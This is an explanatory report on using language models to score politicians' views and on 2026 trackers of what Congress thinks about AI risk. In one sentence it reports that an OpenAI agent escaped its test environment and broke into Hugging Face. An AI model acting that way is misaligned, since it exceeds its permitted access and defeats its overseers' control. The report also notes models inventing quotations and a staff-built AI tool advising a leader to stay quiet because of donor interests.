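*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) compares scores from a panel of three language models with those of human experts. The models scored every sentence of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election, and an expert survey had scored 25 of the parties. The panel's ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.82 on environmental protection and 0.86 on climate change. The panel tended to be further from the experts where the models disagreed more, but the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.43, so agreement among models is a weak reason to trust a particular score.

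The models disagreed partly about which sentences to score. GPT-4o judged 4 percent of the sentences to be on topic, while the other two models judged about a quarter on topic. A panel scoring members on AI could have the same problem if one model counted remarks about deepfakes as statements about AI risk and another did not.

### Reading and recall

Most of Gara's scores come from recall, meaning the models answered from what they had learned in training. In a pilot, one model instead read source documents for 117 of the same cells. The new scores correlated with that model's earlier ones at only 0.65 and differed from them by 3.7 points on average. For this model at least, reading documents changed the scores more than switching to a different model usually did, which was by about 2 points.

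Scores from recall can also be less accurate than a very simple rule. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the names, parties and party blocs of 225 Swiss members of parliament and asked it to score them from 0 (right) to 10 (left) without relying only on party. Its scores differed from scores based on votes by 0.75 on average. Giving every member their party's average score reduced the error to 0.30. The comparison is a little unfair, because those party averages came from the votes themselves, while GPT-5 had to guess how the scale worked. Still, even with three worked examples, GPT-5's error was 0.61.

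Summaries of the members' speeches hardly helped either, reducing the error from 0.75 to 0.73. An analyst who gives the model a person's record therefore can't assume that it affects the score much. The analyst can test this by changing what the model receives and seeing whether the score changes. The table shows invented results of such a test for a Republican senator who has made three statements about AI. The scores measure concern about catastrophic risk on a scale from 0 to 100.

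| What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Name, party and the three statements | 30 |
| The three statements only | 55 |
| The three statements, labelled as a Democrat's | 68 |
| Name and party, but an empty record | 28 |

The full file and the empty one produce almost the same score, so the 30 reflects the senator's name and party much more than anything the senator said. Of the four scores, the 55 best reflects the statements. The analyst could also submit an empty record for an invented Republican. If that scored about 28 too, the party label alone would explain most of the result.

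When the record is empty, a model should give no score, but some models and prompts make that unlikely. Yuan and colleagues' prompt asked for only a number. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested seven models on party manifestos and told them to say so if they were not confident. Claude Sonnet declined to answer 54 percent of the questions about single parties, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined none. A map of Congress made with Gemini might therefore have looked much more complete without containing any more information.

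Removing a name also doesn't guarantee that a model will score a statement on its text alone. It may recognise a famous speech, which is why the tweets in Le Mens and Gallego's test had to be new. It can also infer the speaker's politics from the wording. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models could detect people's political leanings even in apparently non-political text. An analyst can check for this by asking the model to guess the party behind each anonymous statement. If it is nearly always right, removing the names has hidden very little.

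### How party labels change the scores

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested how party labels affect language models' ratings of 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos. One statement read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Four models from OpenAI and Meta each classified every statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration five times, once with no label and once with the label of each of four parties.

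By the researchers' most cautious calculation, the Green label made a positive judgement 14 percentage points more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's label made a negative one 17 points more likely. All four party labels affected the models' judgements, whereas human coders in an earlier experiment with the same statements had reacted only to the Green and Freedom Party labels, not to those of the two centrist parties. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers applied a single calculation to both people and models, the Green label raised the chance of a positive judgement by 22 points for people and 46 for models.

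Those models are now old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current ones. The experiment also shows that rerunning a prompt is a poor way to look for bias, because most of the models gave nearly the same labels across ten runs, including the labels that the party name had influenced.

Knowing a speaker's party helps a reader judge what a vague statement is more likely to mean, and an analyst who only wants to predict a vote should use every clue. But using party is a serious problem when the aim is to find members who disagree with their party. A model that scored Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ted Cruz as typical Republicans, for example, would have missed their split over the moratorium on state AI laws. An analyst can also count party twice, if the model has used it to score the statements and the analyst uses it again to estimate the views of silent members.

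Corti and Siraj told their models not to infer a position from the party's name, but they included a line naming the party with each batch of sentences. They plan to repeat the test without that line. Until then, nobody can tell how much of the panel's agreement with the experts came from the manifestos rather than from the party names.

Using model scores in a later analysis can also exaggerate a pattern. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared human and model labels for the ideology of news articles and estimated how much each depended on the articles' sentiment towards particular topics. Labels from models without special training often implied larger effects than the human labels did, but they were more reliable on whether an effect existed and its direction than on its size. By analogy, a chart of concern about AI by party might correctly show which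 party is more worried but exaggerate the gap.

### Right order, wrong distances

Attia and Chudziak tested whether models could recall how much space eight Japanese and South Korean parties had given to various issues in their manifestos. They used hand-coded data to sort the answers into four levels, from "not a stated priority" to a major emphasis.

Attia and Chudziak asked language models which of a country's four parties emphasised an issue most. The models were right 58.1 percent of the time, while always naming the same party would have been right at most 22.2 percent of the time. When asked for the level of priority a single party gave an issue, the models were right only 22.4 percent of the time, less than the 37.9 percent they would have scored by always answering "not a stated priority". They mostly overestimated the level, calling an issue a moderate or core priority in 72 percent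 of cases when the true figure was 34 percent. Accuracy rose to 95.6 percent when the prompt included the correct levels, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts.

Attia and Chudziak suggest that this happens because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but rarely write what percentage of a manifesto is about welfare. The same is probably true of AI risk. Reporters may call one senator more worried than another without giving either a score.

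Corti and Siraj found a similar pattern when the models did have the texts. Their panel ranked the parties well but placed them about 0.8 points closer to the green end of a five-point scale than the experts did. They think the gap is mainly because manifestos contain promises, while experts also consider what parties do, although the design of the scale may have contributed.

Ranking people in the correct order is enough for some purposes. A campaign with time to brief 20 offices can start at the top of the list, and a journalist can look for the most worried member of a committee. Counting votes also requires accurate values. Suppose five senators' true levels of support for a bill are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 out of 100, and they vote yes above 50. A model that scores them 40, 45, 55, 60 and 65 gets the order right but predicts three yes votes when there will be none. Averages, gaps between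 parties and changes over time also depend on the values of the scores.

Members with known positions can help locate the line between supporters and opponents in a ranking. If the senator ranked 30th has promised to vote for the bill and the senator ranked 40th has promised to vote against it, the line probably falls between them. This only works if the ranking reflects members' views on the bill, and if several members with known positions fall on the expected side of the line.

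A model can also produce a ranking when there are no differences to rank, such as when every member of a committee has the same mild worry about AI. On issues where all four parties in the manifesto data were at the same level, the models were not clearly better than chance at naming the party with the most emphasis.

### Prompts, scales and model versions

Small choices in the procedure can change the scores. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to score texts from 1 to 9, including congressional statements and campaign advertisements. The scores clustered on a few numbers. One model gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity, while comparisons by people showed a much more even spread.

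Comparing texts in pairs gave better results than asking a model for a number. Results were better still when the score was an average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each before answering. If these probabilities are 60 percent for 6, 30 percent for 7 and 10 percent for 8, the most likely answer is 6 but the weighted average is 6.5. The average helps to separate texts that would otherwise tie. Licht and colleagues also found that a small model trained on about 1,000 human comparisons could match or beat a large one that had only a prompt.

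Scores also depend on whether the prompt defines its terms. When Gara added written definitions to the questions, two models' scores moved by 1.8 points on average, and about one in five scores moved by 3 or more. One model had put the Israeli party Likud at +4 on commitment to liberal democracy, apparently because Likud competes in elections. When the definition specified how a party uses power, the score fell to −3. The definitions also reduced the average gap between the two models from 2.8 to 2.5. A prompt that asks about "concern about AI" without saying whether job losses count is likely to cause similar confusion.

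The software that extracts a model's answer can change the result. Attia and Chudziak compared each model's ranking of the parties with the ranking implied by its separate answers about single parties. The two rankings had the same party at the top 86 percent of the time when the models finished with a short labelled line, and 58 percent of the time when software had to find the answer in ordinary prose. In a quarter of the prose responses, the software recorded the same party as having both the most and the least emphasis.

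Scores can depend heavily on which model produces them. On the tweets that Le Mens and Gallego used, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for Democrats correlated with human ratings at 0.27, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4. Even the same open model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave an overall correlation of 0.71 on its developer's service and 0.78 in a compressed version on a laptop. Corti and Siraj therefore fixed the versions they used and archived the raw answers. If a tracker switches models in September and a senator's score rises by 10 points, researchers should rescore the August statements with the new model before reporting that the senator has become more worried. When a model scores policymakers from memory, its scores can also be out of date. A model whose training ended in the summer of 2026 can't take account of the alarm in Congress that September.

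### Invented and misattributed quotations

Asking a model to quote the passage behind each score makes checking easier, and Corti and Siraj did so for every sentence their models scored. But a language model can invent a plausible quotation or attribute one member's words to another. If the model received a text, software can search it for the exact words and reject the score if they are missing. If the model received only a name, the analyst has to find the speech or post. A quotation that nobody can find should count as no evidence, even if it sounds like the member.

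Even when a quotation matches the source exactly, somebody needs to read the surrounding lines, because the member may have been reading out a constituent's letter or describing an opponent's view before rejecting it. A genuine quotation also doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the score. Wu and colleagues point out that a model explaining an answer it has already given may be building the explanation around that answer.

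Ordinary software errors can do the same damage. Gara found that an import had attached 154 of one model's 961 ratings to the wrong party codes. Most of those ratings went to codes that matched no party, and the rest went to three real parties. Until Gara corrected the error, the panel appeared to cover 89 parties instead of 80, and several of the published agreement figures were slightly off. Gara could reassign the ratings because the model's written reasons named the party each one was meant for.

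### Correcting the average with a hand-coded sample

People can't read every record as cheaply as a model can, but they can read enough of them to estimate how far off the model is. The analyst has the model score everyone who has a record, then chooses some of those people at random for careful human coding. The corrected average is

model's average for everyone + average of (human score − model's score) in the sample

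Suppose the model's scores for concern about catastrophe average 40. For 60 randomly chosen members, the human scores average 6 points lower than the model's. The corrected average is 40 − 6 = 34.

The correction has a margin of error because a different sample of 60 members would have produced a slightly different correction. If the gaps between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15/√60, or about 1.9, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 30 to 38. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 25, the coders would have to read about 167 records instead of 60 to get an equally narrow range without the model. But if the gaps varied more than the human scores did, the average of the 60 human scores would be a better estimate than the corrected model score.

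The sample has to be random. If coders picked the members they had heard of, they would mostly read long records, and a model may make different mistakes on those than on a single post. Where possible, coders should not see names or the model's scores, because party labels influence people too, and errors in the coders' judgements carry over into the correction.

Subtracting the model's average error from every score can leave opposite errors in the two parties. Suppose the scores are 10 points too high for Republicans and 2 points too high for Democrats, with equal numbers of each. Subtracting 6 from everyone gives the right average for Congress but leaves Republicans 4 points too high and Democrats 4 points too low. To compare the parties, the analyst needs a separate correction for each, with enough hand-coded members in both. Even then, each correction shifts everyone in a party by the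 same amount, so the ranking within the party doesn't change and a member whose score is badly wrong stays in the wrong place.

The correction is also limited to errors in reading records. If the 60 members in the example came from the 256 whom NOTUS could classify, then the estimate of 34 applies only to those 256. A model could score the other 279 voting members from their names, but the coders would have no records to check those scores against.

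## Published trackers of what Congress thinks about AI

At least five projects mapped Congress's views on AI in 2026. Their headline results seem to conflict, in large part because the projects asked different questions and counted different people. In January, Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* found about 20 members who took artificial general intelligence seriously. In November, Amram counted 162 who took catastrophic risk seriously. NOTUS reported in June that the parties were far apart on AI, but Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found them close on four out of five questions.

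| Tracker | Question | Evidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe, January | How seriously does the member take AGI, extinction and the race with China? | Statements found by Claude and scored by GPT-4o | Everyone except 151 members with no substantial quotes |
| NOTUS, June | Is the member critical of AI, positive or mixed? | Statements and bills, sorted by a journalist | 256 members |
| Newsweek, September | Is the member an AI sceptic or an AI booster? | Votes, sponsored bills and statements | All 537 people it counted |
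| Amram, November | Has the member taken catastrophic risk seriously? | Statements graded by Claude, then partly checked by Amram | 42 senators and 120 House members graded A or B |

Roe's survey cost about $300 to run. The instructions for the extinction score specified a risk to humanity, not just to the US, so that fear of China wouldn't count. A score of 100 on the China scale meant that a member's views on AI were driven only by the race with China. Roe checked many of the quotations and found very few errors, but called the scores noisy.

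The figure of about 20 includes more than just members who fear AI. Roe named 21 members and described seven as interested mostly or entirely in beating China. Only the other 14 showed some concern about safety, and Roe was unsure about a few of those.

Amram asked directly about catastrophe. Claude graded everyone first. Amram then checked nearly all the senators and changed a few grades, but checked the House less thoroughly. The House total could be about right even if many of the names are wrong. Suppose 12 of the 120 House members graded A or B deserved a lower grade, and 12 members with lower grades deserved an A or B. The total would still be 120, but a campaigner using the list would misjudge 24 people.

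The fifth project, DConAI, covers a broader range of AI topics and charts support over time. Amram thought DConAI had probably involved less human review and has suggested merging the two projects.

### When NOTUS asked members about their labels

NOTUS emailed members to ask whether they agreed with their category. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, so about 19 percent of the 256 responded. Press staff for Democrats in the "critical" category called, emailed and texted to say that the label was too simple and that their bosses wanted both innovation and protection for the public.

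Emails led NOTUS to move about a dozen Democrats, including Dave Min, from "critical" to "mixed". Only one Democrat objected to being called positive. The one Republican office that asked for a change said its boss was very positive, not mixed. After these changes, about 80 of the 134 Democrats, or nearly 60 percent, were still in the critical category, down from about 69 percent.

One explanation is that the original coding was wrong. NOTUS usually classed a member as critical for sponsoring a bill with more safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, which would preserve state AI rules. But a member can be enthusiastic about AI and still want safeguards. NOTUS's example of a sceptical statement was a warning by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that without new AI rules the executive branch could trample on Americans' privacy. Wyden was objecting to what the government might do with AI,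 and someone enthusiastic about AI in medicine could say the same.

Min's remark about a revolution has a similar problem. He said that people in members' districts would soon feel AI's effects and that Congress had to deal with the challenges "properly and aggressively and proactively". This demand for action doesn't show whether he thinks AI is good or bad overall. A careful coder might have coded his view as mixed before his office sent anything.

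The other explanation is that the offices softened their positions when a journalist asked. The people contacting NOTUS were mostly communications staff, whose job is to manage a member's public image. NOTUS thought some Democrats were uncomfortable about seeming fully anti-AI, and mentioned the large sums the AI industry was spending on the election.

*Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes an AI program that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, built to track colleagues' posts and draft lines for him. After a former Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning in September, the program suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing the researcher's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he hadn't known about the program and never used its material, so the episode is not evidence about his own choices.

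The direction of the changes doesn't prove that the offices softened their positions. Random coding mistakes would have produced complaints from both sides, but a rule that counts every safeguard as criticism would lead coders to make mistakes in one direction. A better test would be to give the original records to new coders, without the names or the replies, and with a clear definition of "critical". If they put most of the dozen in the mixed category, the coding was at fault, whereas if they put them in the critical category, the offices probably softened. NOTUS's rule is loose enough that it probably explains some of the changes.

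Either way, the final database mixes two standards. If the rule misclassified Min, it probably also misclassified Democrats with similar records who ignored the email and remain in the critical category. If Min's office softened his position, NOTUS replaced a label based on what he told colleagues with one based on what his staff told a journalist. NOTUS could have avoided choosing between the two statements by listing both, with their dates and audiences.

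### What Newsweek's party averages measure

Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1, an "AI Skeptic", to 5, an "AI Booster". Its best-known figures are averages of 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats, which Newsweek's November article confirms are for data centres only. One *Media Monitor* item wrongly presented them as averages for the whole scorecard, while another from the same day described them correctly. The party averages were close in the other four categories: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security.

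The mistake makes Congress look much more divided than the scorecard does. The gap on data centres is 1.67 points. On national security, *Media Monitor* reports that Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4, a gap of 0.5. If the gap were also 0.5 in the other three categories, the average across all five would be about 0.73, less than half the gap on data centres.

It is also unclear how Newsweek scored everyone only three months after NOTUS had found enough material for 256 members. Votes can fill some of the gaps, but the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws is hardly a basis for scoring individual senators. If a scorer gave a 3 to everyone without a useful record, a party could average 3.64 because half its members had records averaging 4.28 and the other half had none.

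After the midterm elections, Newsweek used the scores to argue that support for AI had led members to lose their seats. It reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost, or 87 percent, were AI boosters. Interpreting that figure requires the percentage of boosters among the Republicans who won. If it was also 87 percent, the scores wouldn't help predict who lost. Even if it was lower, the reason could be that the losers came from more competitive districts.

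The Senate figure is less reliable. Newsweek wrote that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two out of five is 40 percent. Newsweek may have counted a third senator, whom it mentioned because she had received donations from the industry, but receiving donations is different from having a booster's record.

### Why they disagree about party

The party split in Roe's survey depends on which view is counted. Of the 21 members Roe listed as taking AGI seriously, 11 were Democrats or independents and 10 were Republicans. Among the 14 with some concern about safety, 10 were Democrats or independents and 4 were Republicans. Six of the seven who cared mostly about China were Republicans. The numbers are small, but they suggest that members of both parties expected powerful AI and differed over what to fear about it.

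NOTUS combined several questions in one label. It rated nearly 70 percent of the Republicans it classified as positive, compared with less than 15 percent of the Democrats. But it could rate a member as positive for wanting faster permits for AI infrastructure, as it did with Senator Mike Lee of Utah. Infrastructure is close to the one subject on which Newsweek found a wide party gap. Some of the division NOTUS found may therefore have been about data centres and power lines, although its categories described attitudes to AI in general.

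How an analyst treats silent members can also change the size of the gap. If an analyst converted NOTUS's categories to Newsweek's scale, with 5 for positive, 3 for mixed and 1 for critical, Republicans would average about 4.1 and Democrats about 2.1, using rounded shares. That is a gap of 2 points. If half of each party had no record and the analyst gave all those members a 3, the averages would become 3.55 and 2.55, and the gap would shrink to 1 point.

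Timing probably contributed too. NOTUS published in June. By mid-September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more broadly willing to regulate AI development, and Newsweek's scorecard came out two weeks later. An October *Media Monitor* summary reports Newsweek's view that party lines were blurring. But timing can't explain everything, because Roe found no obvious party divide over AGI in January, before NOTUS found a sharp one over AI in general.

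### From about 20 members to 162

The count rose about eightfold within a year, from Roe's 20 to Amram's 162. The rise is even larger when measured from the 14 members who showed concern about safety, which is the fairer starting point. But part of it almost certainly comes from a looser standard. Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had helped to write the 2024 plan on extreme AI risks, yet none of them was on Roe's list. A count of people who take catastrophic risk seriously could reasonably include all three because of that plan, without any new statement from them.

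The two projects may also have searched differently. Amram collects posts from X as well as other statements, and a wider search can find more worried members even if nobody has said anything new. Amram's Senate total is for the next Congress, so it can also rise when a newly elected senator who has voiced concern replaces a silent one, even if no sitting senator's views have changed.

Still, members had new reasons to talk about the danger. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over fears about AI. LaCasse, citing Semafor's unnamed sources, reports that the resignation was the main reason for talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on a bipartisan safety bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026)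 reported that, days later, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

These events could have changed members' beliefs or made it easier for members to say what they already believed. Some may only have been repeating a warning from the news. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the warnings had not produced agreement about what to do.

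Joining a group is somewhat stronger evidence than a single post. On the day Amram published the 162, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that it had 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, and that its press release mentioned loss of control over advanced systems. At most 22 percent of the 120 House members with an A or B from Amram were founding members. Two of the three co-chairs, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, were already on Roe's list in January, so their concern predates the caucus.

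Researchers could measure the effect of the looser standard by grading Roe's January quotations with Amram's rubric. This would take little work because Roe published the quotations and the code. If, for example, 60 members earned an A or B from the old quotations alone, the other 102 A and B grades would be due to newer statements, a wider search or the election. Dating each statement and removing new members would help separate these causes.

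That still wouldn't show whether members had changed their minds or only what they said. The most useful cases would be members who had once dismissed the danger and now warned about it, since they had at least reversed a stated position. A member who went from silence to concern may have been worried all along. The evidence so far suggests that more members were talking about catastrophe in November than in January, but it doesn't show that 140 or so had come to believe in it.

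### Quotations that are weaker than they look

Some grades rest on quotations that would also fit a much milder view. Roe listed Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, as concerned about safety, while noting that she had said very little in public. Roe quoted her asking at a hearing whether loss of control could produce an independent AI that the world would have to contend with. Transformer printed another part of the exchange, in which Tokuda called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now", but she began with "your testimony makes clear that", so she was restating the witness's view. A coder who left out those opening words would make weak evidence of her own view look like a firm declaration. She may well share the witness's view, and she did choose to raise the subject.

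Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was on the same list for saying that AI was likely to become "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century". Someone could say that while expecting AI to transform offices and factories but never to match human abilities in general. Roe also listed Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, as possibly concerned about safety because he had recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that AI could kill everyone. Recording the podcast shows that Crenshaw was interested, but not that he agreed with Yudkowsky.

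Beyer's words are much better evidence. Roe quotes him as saying that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too serious to ignore. Beyer named the outcome, gave a probability and drew his own conclusion, so a coder has little to infer.

Amram gave Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, a strong A and quoted him as saying, "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." He could have meant loss of control, but he could also have meant hacking or engineered diseases. Amram says Van Hollen has made many strong statements, so others may support the grade better. Amram contrasted him with Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader Van Hollen was challenging, who got a B. Schumer's milder wording could reflect his job as party leader as much as his beliefs.

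## Why people stay silent, and what private evidence shows

Trackers grade what members have said, which leaves open what to conclude about members who have said nothing. Silence is evidence about a person's views only if worried and unworried people keep quiet at different rates. Suppose that 40 percent of a legislature's members are concerned about an AI catastrophe, and that half of the concerned members are silent, compared with 80 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent member is concerned is

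(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.29

With the two rates of silence swapped, it is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.52

| Silent, if concerned | Silent, if not concerned | Concerned among silent members | Concerned among members who speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 29% | 63% |
| 65% | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

The overall rate of silence is between 62 and 68 percent in all of these cases, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. To do that, the analyst needs to know why members are silent.

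### No opinion, or no time to form one

Some members are silent because they haven't formed a position yet. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe AI in the state legislatures of 2019 to 2022 as a new problem without settled coalitions or party lines, and say some politicians had not worked out what they wanted. Such a member may give one answer after a briefing from a safety group and another after a briefing from a chip company. Asking can even create a position, if an aide writes one to answer the question.

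The table leaves out people with no opinion because it treats everyone as either concerned or unconcerned. Suppose that 30 of 100 members have no opinion and the other 70 are split 40–60 between concerned and unconcerned, as before. The concerned members are silent 80 percent of the time and the unconcerned half the time. About 73 members are then silent, including the 30 with no opinion, and the chance that a silent member is concerned falls from 52 percent to about 31 percent.

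Other members would have a view if they looked at the subject, but they spend their time on something else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, for example, didn't know that the budget bill contained the moratorium on state AI laws. Anyone who took her initial silence as approval would have been wrong.

If low priority explains most of the silence, members should start talking when they get a reason to pay attention, such as a seat on a technology committee or a planned data centre in their district. Someone who expects a catastrophe would tend to make time for the issue, so silence due to low priority suggests a lack of concern, as in the top row of the table.

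### Leaving it to the committee or the party

Legislators can't study every subject, so they rely on colleagues who specialize. For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973), John Kingdon interviewed members of the US House about how they had decided particular votes and found that fellow members were among the strongest influences. A member who plans to follow the committee chair on AI has little reason to make a speech about it. The chair's position is a good predictor of how that member will vote, but it is almost no evidence of what the member believes about catastrophic risks from AI.

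Party leaders may also decide who gets to speak. In *The Politics of Parliamentary Debate* (2015), Sven-Oliver Proksch and Jonathan Slapin argue that where voters choose mainly between parties, as in Germany, leaders protect the party's image by keeping dissenters off the floor. Where politicians depend more on a personal reputation, as in Britain, leaders give rebels more freedom to speak. An analyst who relied on floor speeches would therefore miss more dissent about AI in Germany than in Britain.

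Leaders in Congress can't stop members from posting online, but they can leave them with nothing to respond to. Solender reported that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before its recess, which lasted until after the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". A Republican who preferred to wait for the leadership could easily avoid taking a position that autumn. If members are silent out of deference, many in the same party should speak up within days of a signal from their leader, and in similar words.

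### Staying vague on purpose

Kenneth Shepsle, in *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), treated a vague candidate as a lottery over policies. Suppose 0 means no new rules for AI, 1 means a ban on the most advanced systems, and a voter wants 0. A moderate candidate promises 0.5, while a vague one is equally likely to turn out to be at 0 or at 1. If the voter's displeasure equals the square of the distance between the policy and 0, it is 0.25 with the moderate and averages 0.5 with the vague candidate, so the voter prefers the moderate.

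If displeasure grows with the square root of the distance instead, the moderate causes displeasure of 0.71 and the vague candidate still causes 0.5. The voter now prefers the vague candidate, and so does a voter at the other end who wants the ban. Such voters hate any compromise and don't much mind how large it is. People who feel intensely about AI, on either side, may be like this. If so, a candidate could please both ends by staying vague.

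In the survey experiments reported in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling showed American voters candidates with vague or precise positions. Vagueness did not repel voters overall, and it attracted some. It worked better when the candidates had party labels, because voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them but did not assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party. The experiments weren't about AI, but people unsure of their own preferences were among the voters who tended to accept vagueness, and many people must be unsure what they want done about AI. Both worried and unworried politicians can benefit from vagueness, so this explanation alone would leave the estimate near 40 percent.

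The memo from the program that a staffer of Hakeem Jeffries built recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", according to Mesa. A hearing lets a party show concern without committing anybody to a rule that donors or colleagues might dislike. Jeffries' office said that he never used the program's material, so the memo illustrates this strategy but isn't evidence that he followed it.

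Jeffries did speak publicly about AI. On September 13 he said in an interview that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on it (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). That phrase could refer to a licensing law, a select committee or a round of hearings, so a coder could record strong urgency but no policy position. Many of his colleagues wanted more than hearings. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

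### Hiding a view that would be costly

People sometimes hide a view, or claim a different one, because they fear how others would treat them. Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Who has a reason to do it depends on the audience. On September 14, 2026, in a post that Solender linked to, President Trump called AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". After that, Republicans who feared such an outcome had to contradict the president to say so, while those who didn't could agree with him. The pressure on Democrats may well have run the other way, since a member who found the warnings silly would have had to say so while about half the caucus was demanding votes. An analyst who starts with a 40 percent chance that any given member is worried might reasonably end up near 52 percent for a silent Republican and 29 percent for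 a silent Democrat.

Money is another possible reason for caution, since criticising the AI industry could lose a candidate funding. Super PACs linked to the industry put $79 million into 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, an average of more than $1 million a seat, according to Tech Influence Watch figures quoted by Mesa. The total doesn't show that any candidate kept quiet because of it. Defending the industry could also lose votes. In an NBC News election-day survey, nearly a quarter of voters said that AI and data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another third called them a major factor, and those voters favoured Democrats by 64 to 34. Candidates with either view therefore had some reason to avoid the subject.

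Researchers could test whether spending keeps candidates quiet by comparing candidates in targeted seats with similar candidates elsewhere. If it does, those in targeted seats should say less about AI, and the difference should appear after a group announces its targets and shrink after election day.

Another test is whether members of Congress say more about AI risk once they announce that they are leaving. They should if fear of voters or donors explains their silence, but not if they simply have no opinion. Senator Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote against removing the moratorium, had said two days earlier that not seeking re-election gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", as the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported. His case alone proves nothing, particularly because he opposed the whole budget bill, but dozens of members retire from every Congress,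 and their statements before and after the announcement are easy to collect.

Kuran's theory also explains how a hidden view can surface quickly. In a party with ten worried members, the first might speak whatever happens, the second if one colleague has spoken, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten would end up speaking. But if the second member were slightly more timid and needed two colleagues to speak first, only the first member would speak. The public record would then show one worried member, even though all ten were still worried.

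If the burst of warnings from members of Congress in September 2026 was a cascade like this, the members who had been hiding their concern should have left earlier evidence of it, such as private questions to witnesses or requests for briefings, while those who had only just changed their minds would not have.

### The argument that silence reveals the worst

An argument from economics implies that silence is far more informative than any of this suggests. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. The same reasoning applies to candidates. Suppose a safety group wants to endorse candidates who are worried about AI. Suppose also that candidates' levels of concern are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that each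 candidate has old emails that prove their level.

If nobody publishes the file, the group's best guess for each candidate is 5. Candidates above 5 gain by publishing, so they do. The group then knows that the rest are below 5 and guesses 2.5 for them, so those between 2.5 and 5 publish too. This continues until only a candidate at 0 has nothing to gain. The group can therefore treat silence as proof of no concern.

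For AI risk, the conditions behind this result mostly fail. One condition is that the audience knows the candidate has something to disclose. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows what happens when the audience doesn't know this. Suppose half of the candidates have never thought about AI, can't prove that they haven't, and would on average settle at 5 if they did think about it. Candidates above about 4.1 will publish their views, and those below will stay silent because the audience can't tell them apart from the people with no opinion. The silent group averages about 4.1, well above 0.

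Speaking also has to carry no penalty. In Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), disclosure has a cost, so people disclose only when their news is good enough. If annoying donors hurts a candidate as much as looking 3 points more worried helps, every candidate whose level of worry is below 6 stays silent. The silent candidates then average 3, but some of them are more worried than the typical candidate.

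The argument also requires candidates to prove what they believe about AI, but such beliefs come with no proof, so a candidate at 2 can tell the safety group that they lie awake worrying. It also requires the audience to agree on which beliefs are good news. The safety group's worst case is a candidate at 0, while an industry donor's is a candidate at 10, so they would take the same silence as proof of opposite beliefs.

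Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which one player could reveal a number or withhold it. Players often withheld low numbers, and the people guessing the withheld numbers guessed too high. Voters who judged a silent candidate as generously would give that candidate no reason to speak.

### What members tell their own side

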